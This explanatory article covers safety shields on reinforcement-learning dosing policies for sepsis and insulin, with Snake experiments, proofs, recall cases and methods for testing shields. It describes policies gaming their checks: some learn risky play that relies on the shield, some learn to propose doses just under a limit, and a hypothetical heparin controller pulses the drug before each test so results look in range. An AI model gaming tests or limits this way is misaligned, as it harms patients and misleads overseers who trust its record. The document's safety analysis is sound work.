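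In the main experiment, the policy received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. This rewarded risky play, because the snake had to get close to its opponent to cut it off. The researchers trained four neural network policies for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and one had a shield with a risk threshold of 1%. The other two, with thresholds of 1% and 50%, had what the paper calls an *informed shield*, which also gives the policy −100 points for each blocked action. Each policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

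| How the policy trained | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed almost equally, and chance could explain the differences. With it off, the policy trained with an ordinary shield failed to win in 302 games, compared with 130 for the policy trained without one. A developer who tested only the complete system would not have seen this difference. Rewards during training were also misleading, because all the shielded policies scored higher than the unshielded one.

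The shield also changed how the policies played. All three policies that trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of collecting apples. That strategy is dangerous without a shield, but the shield removed most of the danger. A dosing policy could learn to favor aggressive treatment in the same way if a shield always trimmed its largest doses during training.

Penalties for blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the policy has more trouble connecting a penalty with the danger than it would a crash, because the penalty applies to a turn that could lead to a collision some steps later. They found a similar pattern with a more cautious reward, which gave more points for apples and none for cutting off the opponent. With this reward, penalties under the strict threshold clearly reduced collisions when the shield was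 off, but the policy trained without a shield still did better.

Training with a shield is sometimes better. In an earlier test with a much simpler learner, the researchers kept the shield on for 100 games. The policy trained with the shield won 96, and the one trained without it won 54. Since the shield prevented collisions, the second policy must have lost mainly by collecting apples too slowly. This learner could take into account only the distance to the next apple, so it couldn't learn where the danger was. Crashes during unshielded training probably made it less likely to approach apples at all. A simple policy may perform better if a shield prevents crashes during training, as long as the shield stays on afterward.

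The paper reports only one trained policy for each method in the main experiment, so some of the differences may be due to luck in training. The size of the effect in a game is also weak evidence of its size in medicine, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the game. In Snake, the unshielded policy could also learn from its own crashes, which hospitals can't allow.

### A proof that protection need not cost performance

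*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield, which the paper calls a safety filter, need not keep a policy from learning the best safe behavior.

The definition starts from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. The safe set Ω* and the safe actions A_safe(s) in each state s follow from it in the same way as for the hot water tank, with no risk of failure allowed. A *perfect filter* φ turns each proposed action into a delivered one and meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

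$$\varphi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad\qquad \varphi(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Under the chosen definition of failure, a perfect filter delivers only safe actions and never changes an action that is already safe.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and stays the same, that every training run starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. The rewards and the probabilities of moving between states must also not change over time. There are a few technical conditions as well, such as that the safe set is closed and not empty. Oh and colleagues then prove three claims:

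1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed probabilities, discounting and bounded rewards also converges when the filter is in place.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

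In symbols, the third claim is

$$V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s)\ \ge\ V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon$$

where π_exec is the policy as delivered through the filter, and V*_safe is the highest value that any policy can reach without ever risking failure.

The third claim, that the best result with the filter is the same as the best safe result, follows from the two conditions. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the learner can still use the best safe policy. The filter also allows only safe actions, so nothing the learner proposes can do better than that policy.

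Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal and driving quickly around a circle, with five random starting points for each method. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. With this filter, the car never hit a wall or an obstacle during training. Its final rewards were as good as those of two unfiltered methods on the goal task and better on the circle task. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

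### Why the proof and the game agree

The theorem doesn't contradict the Snake results, because it covers only the policy running with its filter, not the same policy with the filter removed. The right-hand half of the Snake table shows the case with the filter, and the shielded policies lost no performance there.

In fact, the theorem allows that policy to be terrible. In the filtered environment, the reward for a proposed action is

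$$r_{\varphi}(s,a)=r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big)$$

so the proposal gets the credit for whatever the filter delivers. If the filter replaces 0.786 with 0.30, both proposals have exactly the same value. Suppose that 0.30 is also the best safe dose. A policy that proposes 0.786 every time is then optimal according to the theorem, although it would be dangerous without the filter. Oh and colleagues accordingly recommend deploying a policy with the same filter it trained with.

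The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet in medicine. It requires certainty, but no treatment guarantees that a patient in septic shock will survive. If death counts as failure, such a patient is never in the safe set, so the theorem does not apply. A designer could instead define failure as exceeding a maximum dose, which makes a perfect filter easy to build but guarantees only that the system never exceeds that dose. The simulated car also had a known safe state because it could stop, whereas a patient in shock has none. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, which is doubtful because a person's response to insulin varies.

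A real shield will therefore be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Where it is too strict, it may block the best treatment, and training cannot recover the loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives a related guarantee that performance is limited only by how often the shield would interfere with the truly optimal policy.

If a shield is too loose to catch every dangerous dose, patients' safety also depends on how often the policy underneath proposes one. Suppose a shield catches 95% of dangerous doses. If the policy proposes one in 2% of its decisions, about 1 in 1,000 decisions will deliver a dangerous dose. If the policy was never penalized for such proposals while training with the shield, and now makes them in 20% of its decisions, the same shield will let through about 10 in 1,000.

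### A sepsis policy with a fifth of its decisions changed

The best medical example is a sepsis policy that Zhang and Mi (2026) describe in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They used the ICU-Sepsis simulator and wrote four rules based on the 2021 edition of the international sepsis guideline. They trained the policy offline with an automatically weighted penalty for breaking the rules. After training, they added a shield that checked each recommendation against the guideline and changed those that failed.

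| | Policy alone | Policy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 22.88% | 0.41% |
| Decisions changed | – | About 21% |
| Survival in the simulator | 78.4% | Not given in the abstract |

The filter removed about 98% of the violations. Before filtering, the policy had a violation rate of more than one in five, even after training designed to teach it the rules, and that was the lowest rate of all the methods compared. Retraining the AI Clinician with a penalty was similarly disappointing, cutting hazardous recommendations by only 6%.

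If the filter had an independent 21% chance of changing each of the nine or so decisions in a stay, 88% of patients would have at least one decision changed (1 − 0.79⁹). The quality of most patients' treatment would then depend on the filter's substitutes as well as on what the policy learned.

The abstract doesn't explain the remaining violations, though a filter that strictly enforced four rules would normally leave none. In some states, every available treatment may have broken at least one rule, so the filter had to choose the least bad. Or the filter may have checked slightly different conditions from those used to count violations. The rate is low, but if it applies to each decision, about 1 patient in 28 would still receive a treatment that broke a rule. The filter also removed 22.5 percentage points of violations even though it changed only about 21% of decisions. This could happen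 if some decisions broke two rules, or if the changes led patients into states where violations were less common.

The survival rate is harder to interpret because the abstract reports it for the policy before filtering, while the low violation rate is for the policy after filtering. Survival before filtering was 78.4%, with a variation of 1.8 points between training runs. The filter changed a fifth of the decisions, which could have raised survival, lowered it or left it about the same.

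Even without the filter, the policy's 78.4% survival rate is weak for this simulator, where choosing treatments at random and imitating the clinicians both give 78%. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the best possible policy reaches 88%, and two of the five standard algorithms they tested reached 86% after trial and error on hundreds of thousands of simulated patients. Zhang and Mi's policy had a harder task because it learned offline and had to follow four rules, and these restrictions may explain part of the gap. But its survival rate is no evidence that it learned anything useful about treatment.

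Choosing treatments at random scores well because the simulator models any rare treatment as an average of the common ones, which works like a built-in shield. So a dangerous policy can score as well as an expert even without an added shield, and training in the simulator does little to discourage rare treatments.

### Teaching the policy its limits

A shield alone doesn't correct the policy, so researchers have tried to make the policy learn from the shield. Fang and colleagues also favor building limits into training, because clipping doses at a single threshold ignores differences between patients.

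The most direct method is to penalize the policy whenever the shield intervenes:

$$r'=r-\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the shield blocked the action}]$$

where the last term is λ after a block and zero otherwise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* combines such a penalty with a shield that decides when to intervene by using an *advantage function*, which measures how an action compares with a reference choice in the same state. Ordinary learning algorithms can then train the policy without any special handling of constraints. The paper proves safety guarantees for both training and deployment, and in its experiments the shielded policy broke few or no constraints during training while the deployed policy went on to earn high rewards. This is a better result than the one in Snake, where penalties helped only partly, so the method of intervention and the task evidently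 matter.

In medicine, the main risk is that the policy also learns from false blocks. If a rule wrongly blocks high doses for patients with a brain injury, the penalty teaches the policy not to recommend those doses. Correcting the rule later will not bring the recommendation back, because the policy has already learned to avoid it. Meanwhile, the override rate would look excellent, and reviewers would have no blocked recommendations to examine.

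The policy may also learn to stay just inside the limit. With a ceiling of 0.65, it could replace its recommendations of 0.786 with 0.64. This would avoid every penalty, but a patient who needed 0.2 would be little better off.

A hospital could collect blocked recommendations and retrain the policy on them. Each record would contain the patient's state, the proposed dose, the rule it broke and the dose delivered. A block marks a dose as wrong but doesn't show which dose would be right. If the program treats the fallback as correct, the policy will learn to imitate it, though a fallback such as "leave the dose unchanged" may have been meant only as a stopgap. It would be better for clinicians to review the cases, remove the false blocks and choose a suitable dose for each of the others. The patient's outcome can't replace this review, because it reflects the delivered dose, not the blocked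 one.

When a good simulator exists, as in diabetes, the policy can also train partly without the shield and learn from its mistakes on virtual patients. In the main Snake experiment, this produced the best policy with the shield off and no noticeable loss of performance with it on. Results from the simpler Snake learner suggest that this may not hold for every policy, so developers would need to try both ways of training.

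### Guidance before the dose and correction after it

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, combine training and correction in an insulin controller for type 1 diabetes. During training, the reward is highest when glucose is near 112.5 mg/dL. It drops by half when glucose is outside the range of 70–180, and to zero when glucose is below 50. After the policy chooses a dose, a separate module multiplies it by

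$$\frac{G_t}{112.5}\times\left(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\right)^{2}$$

where G_t is the latest glucose reading and G_{t−1} the one before. The module also reduces doses at night and stops insulin completely when glucose is below 80.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients and tested it for ten simulated days. Median time in range was 87.5%, although the policies received no information about meals. No patient spent more than 2% of the time below 70, and severe lows almost never occurred. A conventional controller that did receive meal information achieved 76.5% time in range.

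These results are good for the complete system, but the module may account for much of them. It multiplies the dose by about 1.8 if glucose rises from 170 to 180, and by about 0.73 if glucose falls from 110 to 100. Even a policy that proposed the same dose all day would therefore deliver more insulin when glucose was high and rising, less when it was falling, and none below 80. The module acts as a second controller and, unlike most safety limits, can raise a dose.

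Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of removing various training improvements, but not of removing the module. They argue that the policy does not rely solely on the module, citing one simulated day for one adolescent. Insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast and the morning snack, and they suggest that the policy had learned the meal schedule. But the policy's only input is the past hour of glucose readings, so it could have learned the schedule only indirectly. The module does use the time of day, and its nighttime reduction ends a few hours before breakfast. Running the same test with the module off, and again with the module correcting a constant dose, would show how much the policy had learned.

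### What a high override rate can mean

A hospital cannot turn off the shield to see what the policy would do alone. The override rate is the most accessible sign of this, because the software can record every recommendation before the shield changes it.

A rate of 21%, as in Zhang and Mi's study, could mean that the policy is poor, that the rules are too strict, or that the patients differ from those in the training data. Applying the same rules to clinicians' decisions in similar patients helps separate these explanations. If the rules would block 2% of the clinicians' decisions and 21% of the policy's, the policy is more likely to be the problem. If they would block about 20% of both, the rules should be reviewed first. For the AI Clinician's four hazard rules, the rates were nearly equal, at 2.2% for clinicians and 2.0% for the original policy.

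An average override rate can hide a problem in a small group. If the shield overrides 5% of decisions overall but 40% of those for patients on dialysis, the policy is probably unsuitable for dialysis patients, even with a shield. The rate also doesn't show how large the changes are, since lowering a dose from 0.66 to 0.65 counts as one override, and so does lowering it from 0.786 to zero. If the rate climbs over several months, the hospital may have started treating different patients or measuring something differently.

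A low rate is less informative because the policy may have learned good treatment or only to stay just inside the limits, or its worst recommendations may not break any of the rules.

A simulator study would be most useful if it reported health outcomes and violations for the same policy with and without the shield, and also tested a deliberately bad policy, such as random choice, with the shield. If shielded random choice does almost as well as the shielded learned policy, the shield is providing most of the benefit. At the other extreme, the forecasting shield for diabetes could not make up for a controller that had never learned to control glucose.

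## Harmful recommendations that pass every rule

Harmful recommendations that a shield lets through are called *missed hazards*. Some result from a badly placed threshold, which a designer can move. Others result from errors that no threshold can fix, such as a wrong blood pressure reading.

### Just outside the threshold

The cases in this table are constructed, not taken from patient records. Each one passes all four of the AI Clinician's hazard rules.

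| Patient (pressures in mmHg) | Recommendation | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 58, organs starting to fail | No vasopressor and no fluid | Rule A applies only when MAP is below 55 |
| MAP 110 | Vasopressor at 0.60 micrograms/kg/min | Rule B forbids only doses above 0.65 |
| MAP 80, CVP 18, 12 L of accumulated fluid | Fluid at 240 mL/hour | Rule D forbids only rates above 240 |

The second case is the most striking. A dose of 0.60 is at least three times the typical one, and the patient's pressure is already 45 above the usual target. A dose of 0.80 at a MAP of 94 would pass too. Rule B has two cutoffs, and a recommendation only has to be on the permitted side of one of them. A limit that tightens as pressure rises would work better, for example

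$$v\ \le\ 0.65-0.03\,(\mathrm{MAP}-95)\qquad\text{when MAP is above 95}$$

where v is the vasopressor dose. At a MAP of 110, this allows at most 0.20. The slope of 0.03 is only an illustration, and clinicians would have to choose the real one.

Some harmful recommendations will narrowly pass a rule wherever its threshold is set. Raising the threshold in rule A from 55 to 60 would catch the patient at 58 but not one at 61, and it would override more decisions that were right for the patient. Such cases may also be more common than chance would suggest, because a policy penalized for blocked doses can learn to stay just inside the limits.

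### Facts missing from the record

Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and list several hazards that their rules leave out. One is giving fluid to patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which fluid leaks into the lungs. Suppose such a patient has a MAP of 70, a CVP of 10 and 4 L of accumulated fluid. Another liter over the next four hours passes every rule, although it could make breathing much worse. A rule for ARDS would need the diagnosis as an input, but hospitals often assign diagnosis codes after discharge, so a rule that works on old records may lack the diagnosis it needs during treatment.

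The treatment goal can also be missing from the record. After some brain hemorrhages, clinicians deliberately keep blood pressure high to keep blood flowing to the brain. If nobody has entered that goal, a policy may respond to a MAP of 105 by recommending less vasopressor. None of the four rules forbids this, and the drop in pressure could cause a stroke.

Even people who know the data well can't always tell a deliberate decision from a mistake. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) discuss a patient whose clinicians left MAP at 50 for more than 10 hours, with little or no increase in vasopressor. They find this very unusual at face value and think that factors outside the data most probably explain it. The patient seems to have been receiving some vasopressor already. If so, rule A would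 have permitted the decision, and would also permit a policy to do the same thing for no reason.

A shield can also allow a harmful dose when it has no record of a drug given elsewhere. In the simplified insulin example from earlier, where each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, a shield allows 2.25 units at a glucose of 160 because glucose will then settle at 70. If the patient also has 1 unit still active from an injection that the pump has no record of, glucose will fall to 30.

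### Shielding when part of the state is hidden

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, designed a shield for situations like these. It keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given every action and observation so far, and permits the actions

$$\nu(B)=\{\,a:\ \text{every list that can follow } B \text{ after action } a \text{ is in } W\,\}$$

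Here B is the current list, and W contains the lists from which some strategy is certain to avoid disaster and eventually reach the goal.

Computing W requires knowing which changes of state are possible, but not how likely they are. If the shield's model includes every change that can happen, the system never enters a forbidden state during or after training. To guarantee that the system also reaches its goal, the model must include only those changes, and the policy must keep trying every permitted action. Even then, the guarantee is only that the patient will recover eventually, with no deadline, which is of little use in intensive care.

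The model must also include every reading that each state can produce. If a faulty sensor gives a reading that the model treats as impossible for the patient's true state, the shield rules out that state, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, either from lost fluid or from a failing heart. A large volume of fluid would help in the first case but could be fatal in the second, so the shield blocks it while both causes are possible. If withholding fluid could also be fatal, the shield blocks both choices. Resolving this requires learning more about the cause, for example from an ultrasound of the heart. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent evading a robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and in one example it did so after the shield had blocked two of its moves.

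The researchers tested the shield on six small grid worlds, none of them medical. Agents trained without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations per world during 5,000 training episodes and 1,023 after training. Agents with the shield committed none.

The shield reduced performance in a task where a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. It made the rover go back to recharge whenever bad luck could have left it stranded. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often got there within 13 steps by taking the risk. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes. In the evasion task, the shield hardly improved rewards, partly because it blocked moves that would rarely have led to a collision. The shield does not account for how likely a bad outcome is, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of death the same as an even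 chance. Like the perfect filter described earlier, it could leave a patient in septic shock with no safe starting point.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found the same weakness when they applied this kind of shield to a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. No list had a safe strategy, and the shield blocked almost every run from the start. Their own shield uses labeled data to estimate how often each state produces each reading, with a margin of error for each estimate. It permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under the worst estimates within those margins. The table shows results for a maze with 50 states but only three possible observations, with each shield set to minimize failures.

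| Shield | Failed | Stuck with no permitted action | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carr and colleagues' type | 1–2% | 98–99% | Almost none |
| Worst case within the margins | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Single best estimate, no margins | 16% | 52% | 32% |

None of these would be acceptable in a hospital. In a pole-balancing task, by contrast, the readings almost identified the true state, and about 97–99% of runs finished safely with every shield the researchers could run. Better measurements can therefore matter more than a better shield. Small risks add up here too. If each permitted action is at least 95% certain to be safe, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 25 steps is only about 28%.

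### Wrong and missing measurements

If the policy and the shield depend on the same reading, an error in it affects both. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports that a shield designed to allow for perception errors reached unsafe states less often than shields that assumed perfect perception. This problem can easily arise in insulin pumps. A notice from the pump maker Tandem, posted by the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration), describes software that raises, lowers and suspends insulin based on one glucose sensor. If that sensor reads 160 when glucose is 130, the simplified shield, working as designed, still allows 2.25 units, and glucose falls to 40.

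The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true glucose level, which could lead people to skip or delay insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. By January 7, 2026, the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. A shield using such a sensor would add to the harm by blocking insulin that the patient needed. An earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors involved the opposite error. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that some sensors read too high, which can lead to an insulin overdose, and that two people had been injured.

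These counts don't give a rate of harm, since the notices don't include the number of people who used the faulty sensors. The counts also don't separate people whose pumps acted automatically from those who chose their own doses.

Missing readings can be just as misleading. The FDA lists a recall of Tandem pumps whose software misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. A shield rule such as "do not increase insulin when glucose is falling" would also fail if it relied on that trend.

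In intensive care, a bedside monitor usually gets arterial pressure from a sensor connected to the artery by a fluid-filled tube. If the sensor slips 10 cm below heart level, the weight of the fluid adds about 7 mmHg to the reading. A patient with a true MAP of 50 then appears to have a MAP of 57, and rule A no longer applies. Rules C and D need a CVP reading, so if nobody has measured it and the software fills in a normal value, neither rule can trigger.

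Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, recommend that a system withhold its prediction when it has too little information. That works for a diagnosis, but a dosing system that withholds a recommendation still needs a fallback treatment. A second, independent measurement is a better safeguard. The FDA tells Libre users to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms, and a shield could likewise require a cuff measurement before accepting a sudden change in arterial pressure.

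### Harm between decisions

A recommendation can be correct when the policy makes it and dangerous an hour later. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 72 at 8:00, and the policy recommends a low dose of vasopressor for the next four hours. At 8:40 the patient starts to bleed, and MAP falls to 45. If the shield checks only new recommendations, it does nothing until noon.

Averaging can then hide a period of low blood pressure. If MAP is 80 for three hours and 45 for one, the policy receives a four-hour average of about 71, which looks normal and satisfies rule A.

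Four-hour steps are nonetheless standard. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes. Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on records from 18,377 intensive care stays. With one of their two training methods, policies that used one- or two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall.

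However, the differences were small, and some estimates were based on the equivalent of only 25 to 50 patients. The study estimated survival rather than harm between decisions, so it doesn't show how many dangerous episodes a shorter step would catch.

A shield can run more often than the policy. It could check blood pressure every minute and call a nurse when the current treatment breaks a rule, even if the next recommendation is hours away. This would catch the bleeding patient, but brief dips and noisy readings would cause more false alarms.

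Frequent checks don't help when hospitals measure a quantity only occasionally. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that controls heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and is rewarded when a clotting test is in range. It could learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. Every result would be in range, but the patient would be poorly protected between tests. A shield that relied on the same results would not detect the problem.

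### Too little treatment

If every rule is an upper limit, a policy that never recommends treatment passes them all. For instance, a dose of zero complies with every cap in open-source insulin software. The policy described earlier came close to this when it almost stopped using vasopressors after training with penalties for high doses.

A recent recall shows how much harm missing insulin can do. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps raised false alarms about blocked insulin flow. Each time, the pump suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the fault, and no deaths. A safety check caused these interruptions, not a dosing policy, but a shield with only upper limits would also have treated hours without insulin as safe.

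Another check on the same pump has failed. The FDA has posted a notice that some software versions could wrongly detect a failure of the motor that vibrates the pump for alerts. The notice tells users who get this alarm to switch to a backup method of insulin delivery. Equipment checks can catch faults that dosing rules miss, but they also introduce new faults.

Rules A and C show that a shield can also have lower limits, but forcing treatment is risky too, as the swings in the diabetes simulations showed. A safer shield might call for help instead, for example when glucose has been above 250 mg/dL for two hours and the pump has delivered no insulin.

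### Many permitted doses

At 240 mL/hour, a patient receives 5.76 liters of fluid a day. A 70 kg patient would reach 50 mL/kg, which the sepsis guideline gives as an example of a harmful volume, in less than 15 hours. If the patient loses 1.5 liters a day, accumulated fluid passes 10 liters after about 56 hours. This meets one of rule D's conditions, but the rule still permits the infusion because the rate never exceeds 240 mL/hour. No single recommendation looks unusual, and the override rate stays at zero.

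A limit on the running total would catch this, as limits on insulin on board do for insulin. The limit needs a complete record, including fluid given in the ambulance and fluid used to deliver other drugs, and an exception for patients who are losing blood quickly.

Some damage accumulates without appearing in the measurements. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical automatic ventilator that keeps oxygen levels normal for now but slowly injures the lungs. Every setting could satisfy a rule about oxygen. To prevent the injury, designers would have to know its cause, such as too much pressure or volume, and limit that directly.

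### Why more rules help only in part

Adding more rules could fix many of these gaps, and some of those rules are worth adding. Rules also have an advantage when medical knowledge changes suddenly. If regulators withdraw a drug, a hospital can block it with a rule the same day, but a learned system has no past data on practice without the drug, as Challen and colleagues point out.

But false blocks add up. Suppose that each rule wrongly blocks 0.5% of appropriate recommendations, independently of the others. Four rules together would block about 2% of them, and 40 rules would block

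$$1-0.995^{40}\approx 18\%$$

Conflicts become more likely too, since four rules form 6 pairs that could contradict each other and 40 rules form 780.

Adding rules also doesn't help with hazards that nobody foresaw. Rule writers work from known accidents and clinicians' mistakes, but a learned policy can make mistakes that no clinician would. Reviewing the cases of patients who did badly even though the shield never intervened would reveal some of these mistakes, but only after patients had been harmed.

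A shield is meant to stop a few known disasters, so it may be fairer to judge it by how many of those it stops and how often it blocks good treatment than by the other harmful recommendations it misses. The AI Clinician's four rules would have caught about 20,000 obviously dangerous recommendations in the Boston records, which is valuable even if they missed many others. A short list of rules is also easier to check, and its rules are less likely to conflict.

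This is a fair standard for the shield itself, but not for the whole system. A permitted dose can still harm a patient, so the policy needs its own evidence of safety. Users also need to know how little a passed check means. Challen and colleagues warn that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are multitasking near the end of a shift. A screen that marks "no treatment" as safe for a patient with a MAP of 58 could therefore do more harm than one with no safety mark. It would be better for the screen to list the rules the shield checked and the measurements it used, with the time of each.

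## Testing a shield in simulation and on records

Showing a doctor on screen which rules a recommended treatment has passed is useful only if someone has tested the rules and the software that applies them. Testers have to answer three questions, each of which needs its own methods.

| Question | Main methods | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code enforce the rule? | Boundary tests, deliberate faults, formal verification | A rule forbids doses above 0.65, but the software allows 0.70 |
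| Does the rule capture the hazard? | Comparison with independently labeled cases | Rule A works exactly as written and allows no treatment at a MAP of 58 |
| Are patients better off? | Simulators, estimates from records, and finally clinical studies | The shield stops some overdoses but delays treatment for many more patients |

Engineers call the first kind of testing *verification* and the other two *validation*. A shield can pass verification and still be useless or harmful.

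### Does the code enforce the rule?

The simplest tests use values at each limit and just beyond it. The AI Clinician's rule B forbids vasopressor doses above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min when MAP is above 95 mmHg, so a tester would try at least these:

| MAP | Recommended dose | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.66 | Allow |
| 96 | 0.65 | Allow |
| 96 | 0.66 | Block |
| Missing | 0.66 | Whatever the designers specified, such as asking for a new reading |

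The last test is easy to forget. In many programming languages, checking whether a missing number is above 95 returns "false", so a carelessly written rule B would allow any dose whenever the MAP reading was missing.

Testers can also check the tests by adding deliberate faults to the code, a method called mutation testing. They might delete a rule or change "above" to "below". If every test still passes, the tests would not have caught the same mistake made by accident.

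Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. *Formal verification* proves a statement about every permitted input. The programmer writes down what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterward, and software checks that the second always follows from the first. For a simple cap on dose, this looks like

$$\{\,a\ge 0,\ a_{\max}\ge 0\,\}\qquad d:=\min(a,\,a_{\max})\qquad \{\,0\le d\le a_{\max}\,\}$$

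where a is the recommended dose and d is the delivered dose.

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) applied this method to an insulin system that lets a neural network control a pump within limits. They proved, for example, that the system leaves a minimum time between small automatic boluses and gives one only if glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above target. They also found nine bugs. Three involved invalid values, such as negative results or a possible division by zero; four violated the programmers' statements of what the code should do; and two were missing error handling. They also found cases in which the system could switch to an unsafe state and deliver too much insulin.

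The proofs apply to code written in the language Dafny. The researchers then rewrote that code in Swift to run on a phone. A mistake in the rewriting could reintroduce a bug, so the finished app still needs ordinary tests. The design also assumes that the glucose sensor works within its normal error, which proofs about the dosing code cannot guarantee.

### Why zero violations proves little

A correctly coded shield never breaks its own rules, so counting violations of those rules tests the code and shows almost nothing about the patients. A shield that only forbids insulin doses above 1,000 units would have no violations, but it would protect almost nobody. The steep fall in violations in Zhang and Mi's sepsis study mostly shows that their filter enforced its rules.

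To test whether the rules capture the hazard, the tester has to decide which recommendations are harmful without using those rules. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the tester can deliver the dose and see what happens. Zhou and colleagues labeled an hour of simulated glucose readings as hazardous if a standard risk index for low or high glucose passed a high-risk threshold and was still rising. They based this label on what happened to the patient rather than on the rules under test, which used glucose, insulin on board and the controller's command.

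Hospital records show outcomes only for the doses that patients received. If the policy recommends a different dose, clinicians have to read the chart and judge whether that dose would have been harmful. These reviewers should not be the people who wrote the shield's rules, and they should not know which recommendations it blocked. At least two should review each case to show how often they disagree, because frequent disagreement would make a precise miss rate meaningless.

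### Counting misses and false blocks

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 recommendations and find 200 harmful. The shield blocks 180 of the harmful ones and 300 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| Allowed | 20 | 9,500 | 9,520 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The shield misses 20 of 200 harmful recommendations (10%) and blocks 300 of 9,800 harmless ones (about 3%). Of its 480 blocks, 300 (62.5%) are false. A developer who reports only the 3% makes the shield look much better than it will seem to nurses on the ward, who will find most of the blocks they see unjustified.

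The share of false blocks also depends on how common harmful recommendations are. If a better policy made only 20 harmful recommendations in 10,000, a shield with the same miss rate and 3% rate would block 18 of them and about 305 harmless ones, so about 94% of its blocks would be false. Tests with deliberate faults can therefore understate the share of false blocks in normal use, where hazards are far less common. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, more than a third of the runs were hazardous.

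Small numbers add uncertainty. With 20 misses in 200 harmful cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. Finding no misses doesn't prove that there are none. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent harmful cases is

$$(1-m)^{n}$$

If a shield misses 1% of harmful cases, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 harmful cases is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss.

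Reviewing all 10,000 charts is expensive, but reviewing only the blocked recommendations would reveal the false blocks and none of the misses. Reviewing a random sample of the allowed recommendations would give only a rough estimate of the misses. If reviewers checked 500 of the 9,520 and found one harmful, the best estimate would be 19 misses in total, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one to about 106. The miss rate could then be anywhere from under 1% to 37%. It is more efficient to sample heavily from recommendations close to a limit and from patients who later deteriorated, then correct for the uneven sampling.

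These calculations assume independent cases. *KnowSafe* (2023) describes 17,640 insulin simulations, which combine three fault start times, three fault durations, seven starting glucose levels and 14 error values for each of 20 virtual patients. For questions about how patients differ, the sample size is much closer to 20 than to 17,640. When Zhou and colleagues added faults to the OpenAPS insulin software, the share of runs that became hazardous ranged from 6.7% in one virtual patient to 92.4% in another.

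### The same rules on two simulators

The faults in Zhou and colleagues' tests included freezing a value, setting it to zero, forcing it to its maximum, and adding an error to it. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) bases its test faults on past FDA recalls, so they reflect failures in real devices.

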